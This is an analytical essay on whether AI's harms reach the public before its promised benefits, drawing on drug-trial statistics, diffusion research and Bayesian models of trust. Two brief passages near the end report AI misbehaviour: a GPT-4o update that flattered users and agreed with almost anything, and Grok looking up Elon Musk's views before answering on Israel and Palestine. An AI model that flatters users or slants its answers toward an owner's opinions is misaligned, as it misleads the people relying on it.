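# Why the risks of AI may arrive before its benefits, and what that order does to public trust in AI developers

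## The claim that AI's harms come before its benefits

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems justify their work by large future gains, above all cures for disease, scientific discoveries and lower living costs. So far, many people have instead seen students cheat with chatbots, entry-level job openings decline and data centres go up near their homes. The ordering claim is that AI's harms reach most people before its main promised benefits do, and that this order lowers trust in the companies that develop AI. Critics of the industry make a similar argument, and in August 2026 the head of one of the largest AI companies came close to making it too.

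That month the investor Gavin Baker complained on the "All In" podcast that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was adding to public dislike of AI and, with it, opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as the safety-minded developer, and Amodei often talks about what could go wrong. In a post on X, Baker said he wanted Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*). Amodei rarely posts on social media, but he answered at length on 15 August.

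Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from him or any other AI leader were the main cause. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry and suspect all of them of planning some new way to exploit the public, and that the causes go back decades. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that "we haven't yet ...".

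Earlier in the post, in a part on regulation, Amodei conceded that AI is "structurally" a technology that tends to concentrate power, because of the scaling laws (the pattern that models improve as developers put more computing power into them). This fits another explanation of the distrust, that people are wary of AI developers because a few firms hold the power and keep most of the gains. Decades of suspicion towards companies also fit this explanation rather well. The post therefore touches on three possible explanations: the order in which harms and benefits arrive, the developers' own warnings, and the unequal division of power and gains.

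In his post, Amodei attributed the public's negative perceptions to long-standing suspicion. He called undelivered promises the fairest criticism and said that actually curing cancer would win trust back. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reported him as saying that the negative perceptions exist because the industry has not yet delivered benefits such as cures. But a benefit can win trust even if its absence didn't cause the distrust. Someone who returns a lost wallet, for example, gains trust, though nobody had distrusted them for failing to return wallets before. Amodei's post is therefore weaker support for the claim that AI's harms come before its benefits than Gioino's summary suggests.

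### Three claims in one

The argument about the order of AI's harms and benefits contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the harms reach most people before the benefits do. The second is that people believe the harms have come first. The third is that this belief lowers their trust in AI developers.

Whether AI's harms came before its benefits is a factual question that doesn't depend on public opinion. Answering it means dating the harms and benefits and estimating how many people each has reached, but it is hard to decide what to count. In *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026), a columnist for the technology newsletter Platformer, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, imagined the people of the world reading about AI's benefits and asking "what benefits?". The column then lists harms that people already experience: higher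 electricity bills near data centres, constant low-frequency vibration, and a shortage of memory chips that has helped raise the prices of MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%. But small benefits have arrived too. Kahn described a three-week family holiday on which AI appeared only as summaries in Google Search, which were much more convenient than looking through web pages.

The claim that AI's harms come before its benefits is defensible only if it refers to the large benefits that developers have promised. As a defender of the industry could fairly object, this compares small harms with large benefits. It is much less obvious that small harms came before small benefits, such as better search summaries, and neither the cures nor the catastrophes that Amodei warns about have happened. The narrower claim is still defensible because developers themselves chose the large benefits to justify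 what they ask the public to accept, including new data centres and the loss of whole classes of jobs.

Whether people think AI's harms or its benefits came first depends partly on what they credit for the benefits and blame for the harms. A patient may take a drug that AI helped to find and never hear about AI's role. A graduate who can't find a first job may blame AI when the cause is something else. Platformer points out that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. People could therefore believe that the harms came first when they didn't. They could also make the opposite mistake if they enjoy their chatbots and don't notice a slow harm, such as a loss of skills.

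The effect on trust is the hardest of the three to establish, because it is causal. People might see the harms arrive first and put up with them, or they might distrust developers for reasons unrelated to the order. An OpenAI employee's reply to Amodei's post illustrates the second possibility. According to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, she objected that drug makers deliver advances constantly and still rank among the least trusted industries. She wrote that people also judge a company on things like pricing, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power. One industry is limited evidence, and drug makers might be trusted even less without those advances, but anyone who believes the order affects trust has to explain such cases.

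### What "trust" means

Much of the public argument about trust in AI confuses several different things. Research on organisations usually starts from a 1995 paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is central to this definition, so a customer who can check every answer a chatbot gives, and who loses nothing if one is wrong, hardly needs to trust anyone.

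In their model, that willingness rests on three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is competence in the relevant domain, which for an AI company means building systems that work and keeping them under control. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond the profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, which for an AI company surely include telling the truth and keeping promises. The model also includes a person's general propensity to trust, which exists before they know anything about the other party.

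Trust in AI developers, then, is a willingness to rely on them to act competently, honestly and in the public's interest. Amodei's post touches on all three qualities without distinguishing them. The suspicion that companies are out to exploit people is a doubt about their benevolence. When he writes that most people now find the promise of a cancer cure deceptive, he describes a doubt about integrity. The failure to deliver the cure so far could be a reason to doubt developers' ability, but only if the cure should have arrived by now. The public has also distrusted companies and governments for decades, which probably reflects a low propensity to trust. If so, AI developers may have started at a disadvantage whatever they did.

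Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's three qualities describe how trustworthy the other party looks to the person deciding, not how trustworthy it is. A company can therefore be trusted more or less than it deserves. If AI developers do not deserve much trust, then low trust is accurate, and the companies need to improve their conduct. Baker and Amodei mostly skip this point in their exchange.

Sentiment towards AI is how worried or excited people feel about the technology itself, and surveys often measure it in place of trust. The Next Web, for example, supports Amodei's premise with a Pew Research Center finding that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. That finding supports the part of the premise about a negative view of AI, but it is little evidence of how people see Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who fears AI can still think well of a particular company that builds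 it carefully, and someone who loves AI can distrust every company that sells it.

Baker and Amodei seem to have been discussing different things. Baker complained about public sentiment towards AI and its political results, such as resistance to data centres. Amodei replied with a theory of trust in institutions. Both could be right, because warnings might make people more afraid of the technology without making them think the person warning them is dishonest.

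The use of AI is poor evidence of trust in it. Gioino mentions a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use keeps rising. People often use things they distrust because they are convenient, because their employer expects it, or because they can check the result. Trusting AI in such a poll also doesn't mean trusting its makers, since respondents may have been thinking about whether a chatbot gets its facts right.

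### What the developers promised, and by when

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the fullest statement of the promised benefits. In it he guessed that AI could give the world the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that enough extra talent could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

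The results Amodei expected include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a reduction of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also hoped for less poverty and better government. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right. He called its contents guesses and expected the list to be wrong in its details.

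The condition that people most often drop is the starting point. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, and he defined that term with some care:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, including directing experiments.
- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time.
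- It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. On what he called an aggressive timeline, all the medical achievements on the list would be complete 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036.

Powerful AI had not arrived by January 2026, when *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the definition and estimated that such AI was perhaps one to two years away, or considerably further. If it arrives in 2027, the 5 to 10 years will end between 2032 and 2037. A sceptic will notice that the estimated wait stayed about the same over fifteen months. The earlier estimate was only "as early as", so the slip is small and is weak evidence of bad faith, but it is hard to hold anyone to a promise whose starting date can move.

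Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has given dates more readily for what AI systems will be able to do than for how the public will benefit. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman (2025) expected systems that can work out novel insights in 2026 and, possibly, robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. These are capabilities, and a system could produce new insights without improving any patient's health. Altman describes the benefits more vaguely and places them later. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which people with good governance could in theory have anything else. He mentions cures only as something people will soon be impatient for, and gives no date. The essay also says that whole classes of jobs will go away, so a reader who takes its promised benefits seriously has to take that harm seriously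 too.

### Overdue or only awaited

The big benefits are not late by the dates in Amodei's essay. Even if powerful AI had existed since the first day of 2026, the period in which he expects the medical breakthroughs would not begin until 2031. So when he conceded in August that the industry hasn't delivered and that this is "totally on us", he conceded more than his own timeline required.

Part of the reason is probably that people hear the promise without its conditions. They hear that "AI will cure cancer," a phrase that Amodei himself wrote had become a cliché. In a 2026 *Financial Times* op-ed quoted by Platformer, Altman offered "the power to heal people, to discover cures" and abundance on a scale the world has never known, but that line gives no date that anyone could check. Altman has also made it harder to ask for patience. His 2025 essay opens by declaring that the takeoff has started,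 and in July 2026 he said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He thinks the singularity happens bit by bit, so he can say this without implying that the cures are due, but someone who sees only the announcement could reasonably ask where they are.

The companies also make money from AI's promised benefits before those benefits arrive. The Next Web reported in August that backers expected Anthropic's coming stock market listing to value it at $2 trillion, a price based almost entirely on what the technology will do. In his post, Amodei hoped for "early glimmers" within months and incredible results within years; on that timeline, the listing would come first. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he also pledged to make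 no empty promises in the meantime and to be honest about the risks.

None of this affects the claim about timing, which can be true even if every developer keeps its word. It would be true, for example, if harms came in 2026 and cures in 2031. The dates do matter for trust, because a missed deadline would give people good reason to doubt a company's ability or its honesty. Amodei's deadline is at least four years away, so anyone who distrusts him over cancer today must have another reason, perhaps a guess that the cure won't come or that other people will get it.

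## Why harms can reach people faster than benefits

One reason harms can reach people faster than benefits is that they often require fewer people to cooperate. A student who wants a chatbot to write an essay needs only an account and a free evening. The school doesn't have to approve, the teacher doesn't have to know, and even a mediocre chatbot can write a passable essay. A patient waiting for a drug that AI helped to find needs researchers to identify the molecule, volunteers to test it, a regulator to license it, a factory to make it, and an insurer or health service to pay for it. Each of them can delay the drug, and almost any of them can stop it.

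When steps have to happen in sequence, each one adds time and another chance of failure, so a long chain is slow and unlikely to finish. Cheating with AI takes only one step, and a million students can start in the same week without coordinating or waiting for one another.

Some early harms need more than a single user, but still not many people. One executive can stop a company from hiring junior staff because they expect AI to take over the work, whether or not it can do so yet. Expectation alone has already moved markets. Software and data stocks fell in early 2026 after Anthropic gave its Claude Cowork product new plugins for legal, finance and sales work. *The pause before the gale*, from Faster, Please!, attributes the fall less to company earnings than to investors' unease about AI. By contrast, a medical cure can't help patients until it has been developed.

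Data centres can also impose costs early by pushing up electricity bills. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025), who works at Anthropic, notes that power is typically under 10% of what a data centre costs. Its owner can therefore pay far above the market rate without much effect on the total, and households on the same grid may then have to pay comparable prices. A data centre needs permits from a local authority, but not the consent of every household whose bill might rise.

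Competition can delay slow benefits further, though the evidence here is a single case. Carlini quotes a passage from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* about the Chinese company Baidu, where staff working on AI for drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their computer chips so that the company could build a rival to ChatGPT.

### The arithmetic of a new drug

Of the promised benefits, cures have the best-documented waiting time. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated how long each stage of drug development takes and how often a drug gets through it, using mostly data from 2000 to 2018. In human trials, Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests whether the result holds in a larger group. The US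 regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence. The months below are counted from the start of one stage to the start of the next because stages can overlap.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Chance of getting through | Share of candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 60.2% | 40.9% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 35.9% | 14.7% |
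| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 65.5% | 9.6% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 88.3% | 8.5% |

The months add up to 117.1, or about 9.8 years. Multiplying the chances of success gives 0.680 × 0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 = 0.085, so roughly one candidate in twelve becomes an approved drug. In the same data, cancer drugs take about 11 years, and 4.1% of candidates succeed, or one in 24.

If AI halved the length of the first stage and changed nothing else, the total wait would fall by only 13%, or 15.6 months, to about 8.5 years. The odds of success would stay the same.

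The first stage in these figures probably leaves out most of the search for a molecule, so they somewhat understate the time AI could save. Santoro (2026) puts the traditional time from choosing a biological target to having a finished candidate at four to six years. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reports doing it in about 18 months. If a five-year search comes before everything in the table, the total is 14.8 years. Halving the search would save 2.5 years, or 17%. Matching Insilico would save 3.5 years, or 24%, but still leave more than 11 years.

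The time estimates vary, and the recent ones are mostly longer. The table gives 7.2 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a paper on rare-disease drugs, gives 10.5 years for the same period of development in 2011–2020, though it also cites a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs. An executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, wrote in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). An AI model can draft a trial plan in an afternoon, but the company still has to find patients willing to take part.

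Estimates of success differ even more. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1 at 6.7%, using data from 2014 to 2023. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found 13.8% for 2000 to 2015. Much of the difference seems to come from method. Wong and colleagues followed each drug's whole path and filled in missing trials, but they got 6.9% when they multiplied the success rates of each phase using the same data. The table implies 12.5% for drugs entering Phase 1. By any of these figures, most drugs that enter human trials fail.

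AI could improve success rates as well as speed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs recently passed Phase 1 75% of the time and did about as well as other drugs in Phase 2, though the sample is small. Putting 75% into the table raises the overall chance of success from 8.5% to 10.6%. Doubling the Phase 2 rate instead would raise it to 17%. Each trial would take as long as before, but researchers would waste fewer years on drugs that don't work, so patients with a given disease would probably get a working drug sooner.

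Phase 2 is hard to improve because it tests the biological idea behind the drug. Santoro argues that models are good at designing molecules because chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data, whereas researchers understand the causes of disease only partly. *Six decades of evidence*, a review of past failures, attributes about 77% of reported clinical failures to biological factors. It also finds that 80% to 91% of drugs have failed in the clinic since the 1960s, even though laboratory tools improved enormously over that period.

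Santoro also calls discovery the cheap part of drug development, which is only partly right. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the laboratory stage makes up 6.8% of the direct cost of a successful drug, but 40.2% once they count failed drugs and the money tied up for years. Faster early work could therefore save companies a lot of money even where it saves little time. They could spend the savings on testing more candidates, though patients would still see the results only after the trials.

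Even after a drug is approved, patients may not get it. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched somewhere in the world in 2025, 30 of them only in China. Sertkaya and colleagues note that high prices also make patients more likely to skip their medication.

### What more intelligence can't hurry

Amodei expected obstacles like these. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrowed an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He asked what would run short once intelligence was plentiful, and listed five limits:

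- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer wouldn't help much.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
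- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Most of the delay in the drug table comes from the first and fourth of these, because trials have to wait for human bodies to respond and for institutions to act. Amodei thinks some of the institutional delay is unnecessary. He also thinks that only physical laws are absolute, and that AI will find ways around the other limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments or by helping to improve the trial system. A comment in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks.

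Amodei's schedule gives powerful AI 5 to 10 years to beat nearly all cancer. Suppose it produced a cancer drug ready for human trials on its first day. At the speeds in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, trials and review would take another 8.4 years, and the drug would have about a 6% chance of approval. Meeting the schedule would therefore take much faster trials or much better odds, and probably both. Faster trials are possible. Covid-19 vaccines went from a published virus sequence to emergency authorisation in under a year, but they had two advantages that most cancers don't offer: huge public funding and a virus so widespread that trials got results quickly.

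### Why firms are slow too

Lower living costs don't have to wait for a drug regulator, but they may still take decades because they depend on firms producing more with the same workers and materials, and firms are slow to change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four things that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming able to do something and most people gaining from it.

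Availability is a poor measure of how far this process has gone. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By late 2025, only about 10% of firms used AI regularly, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate quoted in Faster, Please!

Their main historical example comes from the economist Paul David, who studied how American factories switched to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts, and owners placed their machines where the shafts could reach them. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else, and they gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This also changed what workers did and how firms hired and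 trained them. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits were still hard to find in the productivity statistics.

The way productivity is measured can make such a delay look longer than it is. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a technology like electricity or AI has to invest in new procedures, training and usable data. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this work but miss most of the value it creates. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises steeply, like the letter J.

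In a hypothetical firm of 100 workers, each worker normally produces one unit of goods a year. For two years the firm moves ten workers from production to reorganising the business around AI, and we value a year of each worker's reorganising at one unit too. In the fourth year everyone returns to production, and the new way of working raises output by 20%.

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with investment |
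|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In years 2 and 3 the official figures show a 10% fall, although the workers are as productive as before. In year 4 they show a 33% jump, but the real gain is 20%, and some of that is the return on 20 worker-years that nobody recorded as an investment.

This example only partly supports the claim that harms can reach people before benefits do. The firm makes fewer goods in years 2 and 3, so its customers may have to wait for lower prices. But the dip in measured productivity isn't a harm in itself, nor is it proof that gains are coming, because a firm that wasted ten workers a year on a useless reorganisation would show the same dip.

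Faster, Please! gives an optimistic account of this delay. In the near term, entry-level jobs perhaps become scarcer and many workers' wages lag behind productivity, while firms willing to rethink how they work pull ahead. Larger gains in pay and productivity come later, along with faster drug discovery. On this view, the delay is no reason to doubt the promised benefits, but the people who lose out first may not benefit later.

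Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on a LessWrong mirror site, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI an ordinary technology. Even if these critics are right and everything speeds up later, a slow start is enough to put the large benefits after the early harms.

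Narayanan and Kapoor pose a more direct challenge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. If so, slow deployment should hold back the harms as well. In medicine it often does. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as who is likely to commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and they think safety is a major reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

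These limits don't hold back cheating or companion chatbots, because a person can start using a chatbot just by downloading it. So the slow deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe delays the large benefits, along with harms like a bad sepsis tool, but does little to delay the harms people can do with a consumer product. Companies can also withdraw a product quickly. Carlini recalls an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew it after a single weekend, but users had already encountered the problem.

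### The attacker's head start

Severe misuse, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, can also come before the defence against it, because an attacker can use a new capability as soon as a model has it. Carlini adds that an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, so even a model that usually fails is useful to someone who can try again cheaply. When CyberGym, a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known flaws, came out in 2025, the best model found about 13% of the flaws. By that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could find 66% given thirty attempts, and newer models do much better.

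Defenders, like drug developers, need everything to go right. If an organisation runs 200 systems and has an independent 99% chance of fixing each one in time, it has only a 13% chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of fixing them all. An attacker who can search the whole network therefore has an 87% chance of finding at least one vulnerable system. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, and a developer can shorten attackers' head start by giving defenders a new model first, but somebody still has to install every fix. The head start should be shorter for biological weapons, since an attacker would also need a laboratory.

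### Fast benefits and slow harms

Many benefits don't need anyone's approval either. A student can get an equation explained, a programmer can get help with a bug, and a traveller can translate a letter. Narayanan and Kapoor use translation as an example of a product that large language models have made almost trivial to build. They also list translation among the few occupations that have lost a substantial number of jobs. In translation, the benefit probably came slightly before the harm, because clients had to find machine translation useful before they stopped paying translators.

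People seldom keep using a product that gives them nothing, so users of many consumer products probably get at least a small benefit straight away. A student who cheats with AI, for example, usually gets a free evening. The early harm often falls on someone else, such as a classmate who did the work, or on the same student at exam time. "Harms come first" therefore describes the experience of people who use AI little or not at all better than that of its keenest users.

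Some harms are also slow. People lose skills over years of not practising them. A software company can stop hiring junior engineers immediately but may not run short of senior ones for a decade, and Carlini notes that companies get little reward for planning that far ahead. Concentrated power can also take time to build up. In 2025, according to Carlini, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about Israel and Palestine. Its developers said this was unintended and they had fixed it. Such behaviour can't do much damage to public debate while a chatbot has few users, but it could if hundreds of millions of people consulted the chatbot every day.

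The causal argument therefore separates effects by how much cooperation they need, whether they are good or bad:

| | One user or one firm can bring it about | Many people or institutions have to act or change |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | Tutoring, translation, coding help, search summaries | Cures, lower living costs |
| **Harms** | Cheating, dependence on companion chatbots, cuts in junior hiring, many cyberattacks | Widespread loss of skills, concentrated power |

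Scientific discovery, another promised benefit, can reach people quickly or slowly. Other mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, while a theory about what causes Alzheimer's disease has to go through years of trials before it helps a patient. The mechanism therefore gives good reason to expect cheating before cures, but no reason to expect cheating before tutoring or concentrated power before cures.

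The order also depends partly on what societies choose to check before products go on sale. Regulators make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, which delays good drugs as well as bad ones. If regulators required the same proof for companion chatbots, some of the early harms would arrive later, and so would whatever comfort lonely people get from the chatbots.

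## How the order could affect trust

Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation at Harvard, wrote that opposition to a new technology grows when the public expects to feel its risks soon and its benefits only in the long run. He made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, which summarises his book *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). The book covers 600 years of controversies, from attacks on coffee to arguments about gene editing. Juma added that telling sceptics a technology will help future generations doesn't protect anyone from the present generation's anger.

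Juma thought that people resist the loss of income, identity, power or a way of seeing the world, rather than novelty itself. In The Conversation's interview *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people only have to perceive a loss to resist, with or without evidence. On this account, someone can fully believe the promises of future cures and still object to AI, because the data centre is being built next door this year and the cure may come in the 2030s.

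Juma gave the mobile phone as an example of fears fading. Many Africans worried at first that phones might cause cancer, but he said the worry waned as the benefits became more evident. Years of use without an obvious rise in cancer may also have eased the worry.

People don't seem to oppose a technology just because its benefits are distant. Early tractors were hardly better than horses, and Motorola's first mobile phone, launched in 1983, cost $4,000 and gave 30 minutes of talk time after a ten-hour charge. Americans mostly joked about the phone. People organise against a product when they expect it to harm them.

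Juma's case studies can't establish how often this happens, because he picked technologies that people had resisted. Others may have brought early harms and late benefits without much opposition. He also wrote about opposition to technologies, not distrust of companies, and he gave equal weight to the fear that only a few people will gain.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's AI community, applied the argument to AI developers in a 4 June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Sun granted that people notice small benefits, such as writing emails faster, but said they also see AI's effects in low-quality generated content, a harder job search, or a child who cheats on all their homework. When developers reply that AI might cure cancer, she said, people ask, "Where is the cancer cure?" After enough repetitions, Sun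 said, "you're just not a credible actor anymore."

Juma describes people who object to facing the risks before they see the benefits, which could make them doubt that developers care about them. In Sun's account, people stop believing that the benefits will come, which means they doubt developers' honesty or competence. Sun bases this on what she hears in conversation, and she doesn't present missing cures as the whole explanation. She thinks that the campaigners she calls "AI populists" object mainly to a wealthy few gaining control.

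Sun's argument also has a gap. The cures aren't late by the dates in Amodei's essay, so it isn't obvious that a reasonable person should think less of developers for not having produced any yet.

### How much a missing cure should count

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI developers will one day deliver a major benefit. The observer also thinks that, if they are going to deliver one, they have a 20% chance each year of showing it. Then three years pass without a major benefit.

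Developers who will eventually deliver had an 80% chance of showing nothing in any one year, so their chance of showing nothing for three years was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. For developers who will never deliver, that chance was 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two chances. The odds that developers will deliver fall from 1:1 to 0.512:1, which lowers the probability from 50% to 0.512 / 1.512, or about 34%.

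The observer has also seen harms over those three years. Suppose such harms are twice as likely from bad developers, the ones who will never deliver, as from good ones. Seeing them then halves the odds that the developers are good, to 0.256 to 1, or a probability of about 20%.

A more patient observer also starts at even odds but expects good developers to have only a 2% chance of producing a benefit each year. Even good developers would have a 94% chance of producing none in three years (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), so this observer's estimate that the developers are good falls only slightly, to about 48%. The same harms then lower it to 32%.

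| What the observer has seen | Belief after expecting 20% a year | Belief after expecting 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year without a major benefit | 44% | 49% |
| 3 years without one | 34% | 48% |
| 10 years without one | 10% | 45% |
| 3 years without one, plus early harms | 20% | 32% |

Sun's argument therefore depends on the dates people were led to expect. Someone who read Amodei's timeline closely would have seen almost no chance of a cancer cure by now and should be about as patient as the second observer. Someone who heard the promise without the timeline could reasonably have expected a 20% chance or more each year. Developers who make the benefits sound close can raise money and attract staff, but they also shorten the time before reasonable people start to doubt them.

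For the patient observer, nearly all the lost trust comes from the harms, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether harms really are twice as likely from bad developers. Early harms should lower trust to the extent that a trustworthy company would have avoided them. For cheating, the figure of twice as likely looks too high. A chatbot that can explain an essay topic well can usually write the essay too, so even a company with the best intentions would have made cheating easier. The flattering version of GPT-4o is stronger evidence against its developer, because a more careful company might have caught the problem before release.

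The example also weakens the claim that order matters. In it, one harm halves the odds and one modest benefit doubles them. Someone who reasons consistently and starts with a belief of 50% will end at 50% in either order, after dropping to 33% if the harm comes first or rising to 67% if the benefit does.

Between the two events, though, the person who saw the harm first is at 33%, and the person who saw the benefit first is at 67%. If most people are still waiting for the large benefits, this temporary effect could explain a good deal of present distrust. We would then also expect trust to recover once the benefits come.

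In simple tasks, the order of evidence usually has little effect on what people believe. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, asked participants to guess which of two states was true from four clues that arrived one at a time. The order of the clues made almost no difference for most participants, but between a quarter and a third overreacted when the latest clue contradicted the earlier ones. Their belief in the state that most of the clues favoured was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the contrary clue came last than when it came earlier. Its exact position hardly mattered if it wasn't last. Experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found that people gave extra weight to the latest item when the evidence was mixed, even after training.

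If people give more weight to the latest news, developers would benefit from having the harms come first. A cure in 2035 would count for more than cheating in 2025. An early cure followed by a wave of job losses would hurt them for the same reason. But people don't have to judge the motives or honesty of laboratory clues, such as coloured balls in an urn. A lasting effect of order would have to come from something that Sarnoff's task leaves out.

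### Why the damage might last

One possible reason the order matters is that trust is easier to lose than to gain. In research on nuclear energy, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that bad events lowered people's stated trust much more than good events raised it, which he called the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust.

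The asymmetry between harms and benefits can explain why trust ends up low, but it can't by itself make their order matter. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a developer is trustworthy, and that a harm divides the odds by four while a benefit doubles them. If the harm comes first, the observer's confidence falls to 20% and then rises to 33%. If the benefit comes first, it rises to 67% and then falls to the same 33%.

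The order has a lasting effect on trust only if early bad news changes how people take later good news. Some evidence suggests that existing distrust has this effect. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) surveyed people about the nuclear power and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, they also saw the good news as less positive and found bad news more informative than good.

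Suppose that a benefit in the example normally doubles the odds but multiplies them by only 1.5 for someone whose belief has fallen below 50%. If the harm comes first, the odds go from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is a belief of 43%. If the benefit comes first, they go from 1 to 2 and back to 1, which is 50%. The order now makes a difference of seven percentage points, and a longer run of early harms could make a bigger one.

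People can reasonably discount good news about a company they distrust, especially when the company itself announced it. To be consistent, they would also have to discount the good news they accepted before they became suspicious, but most people probably don't do this.

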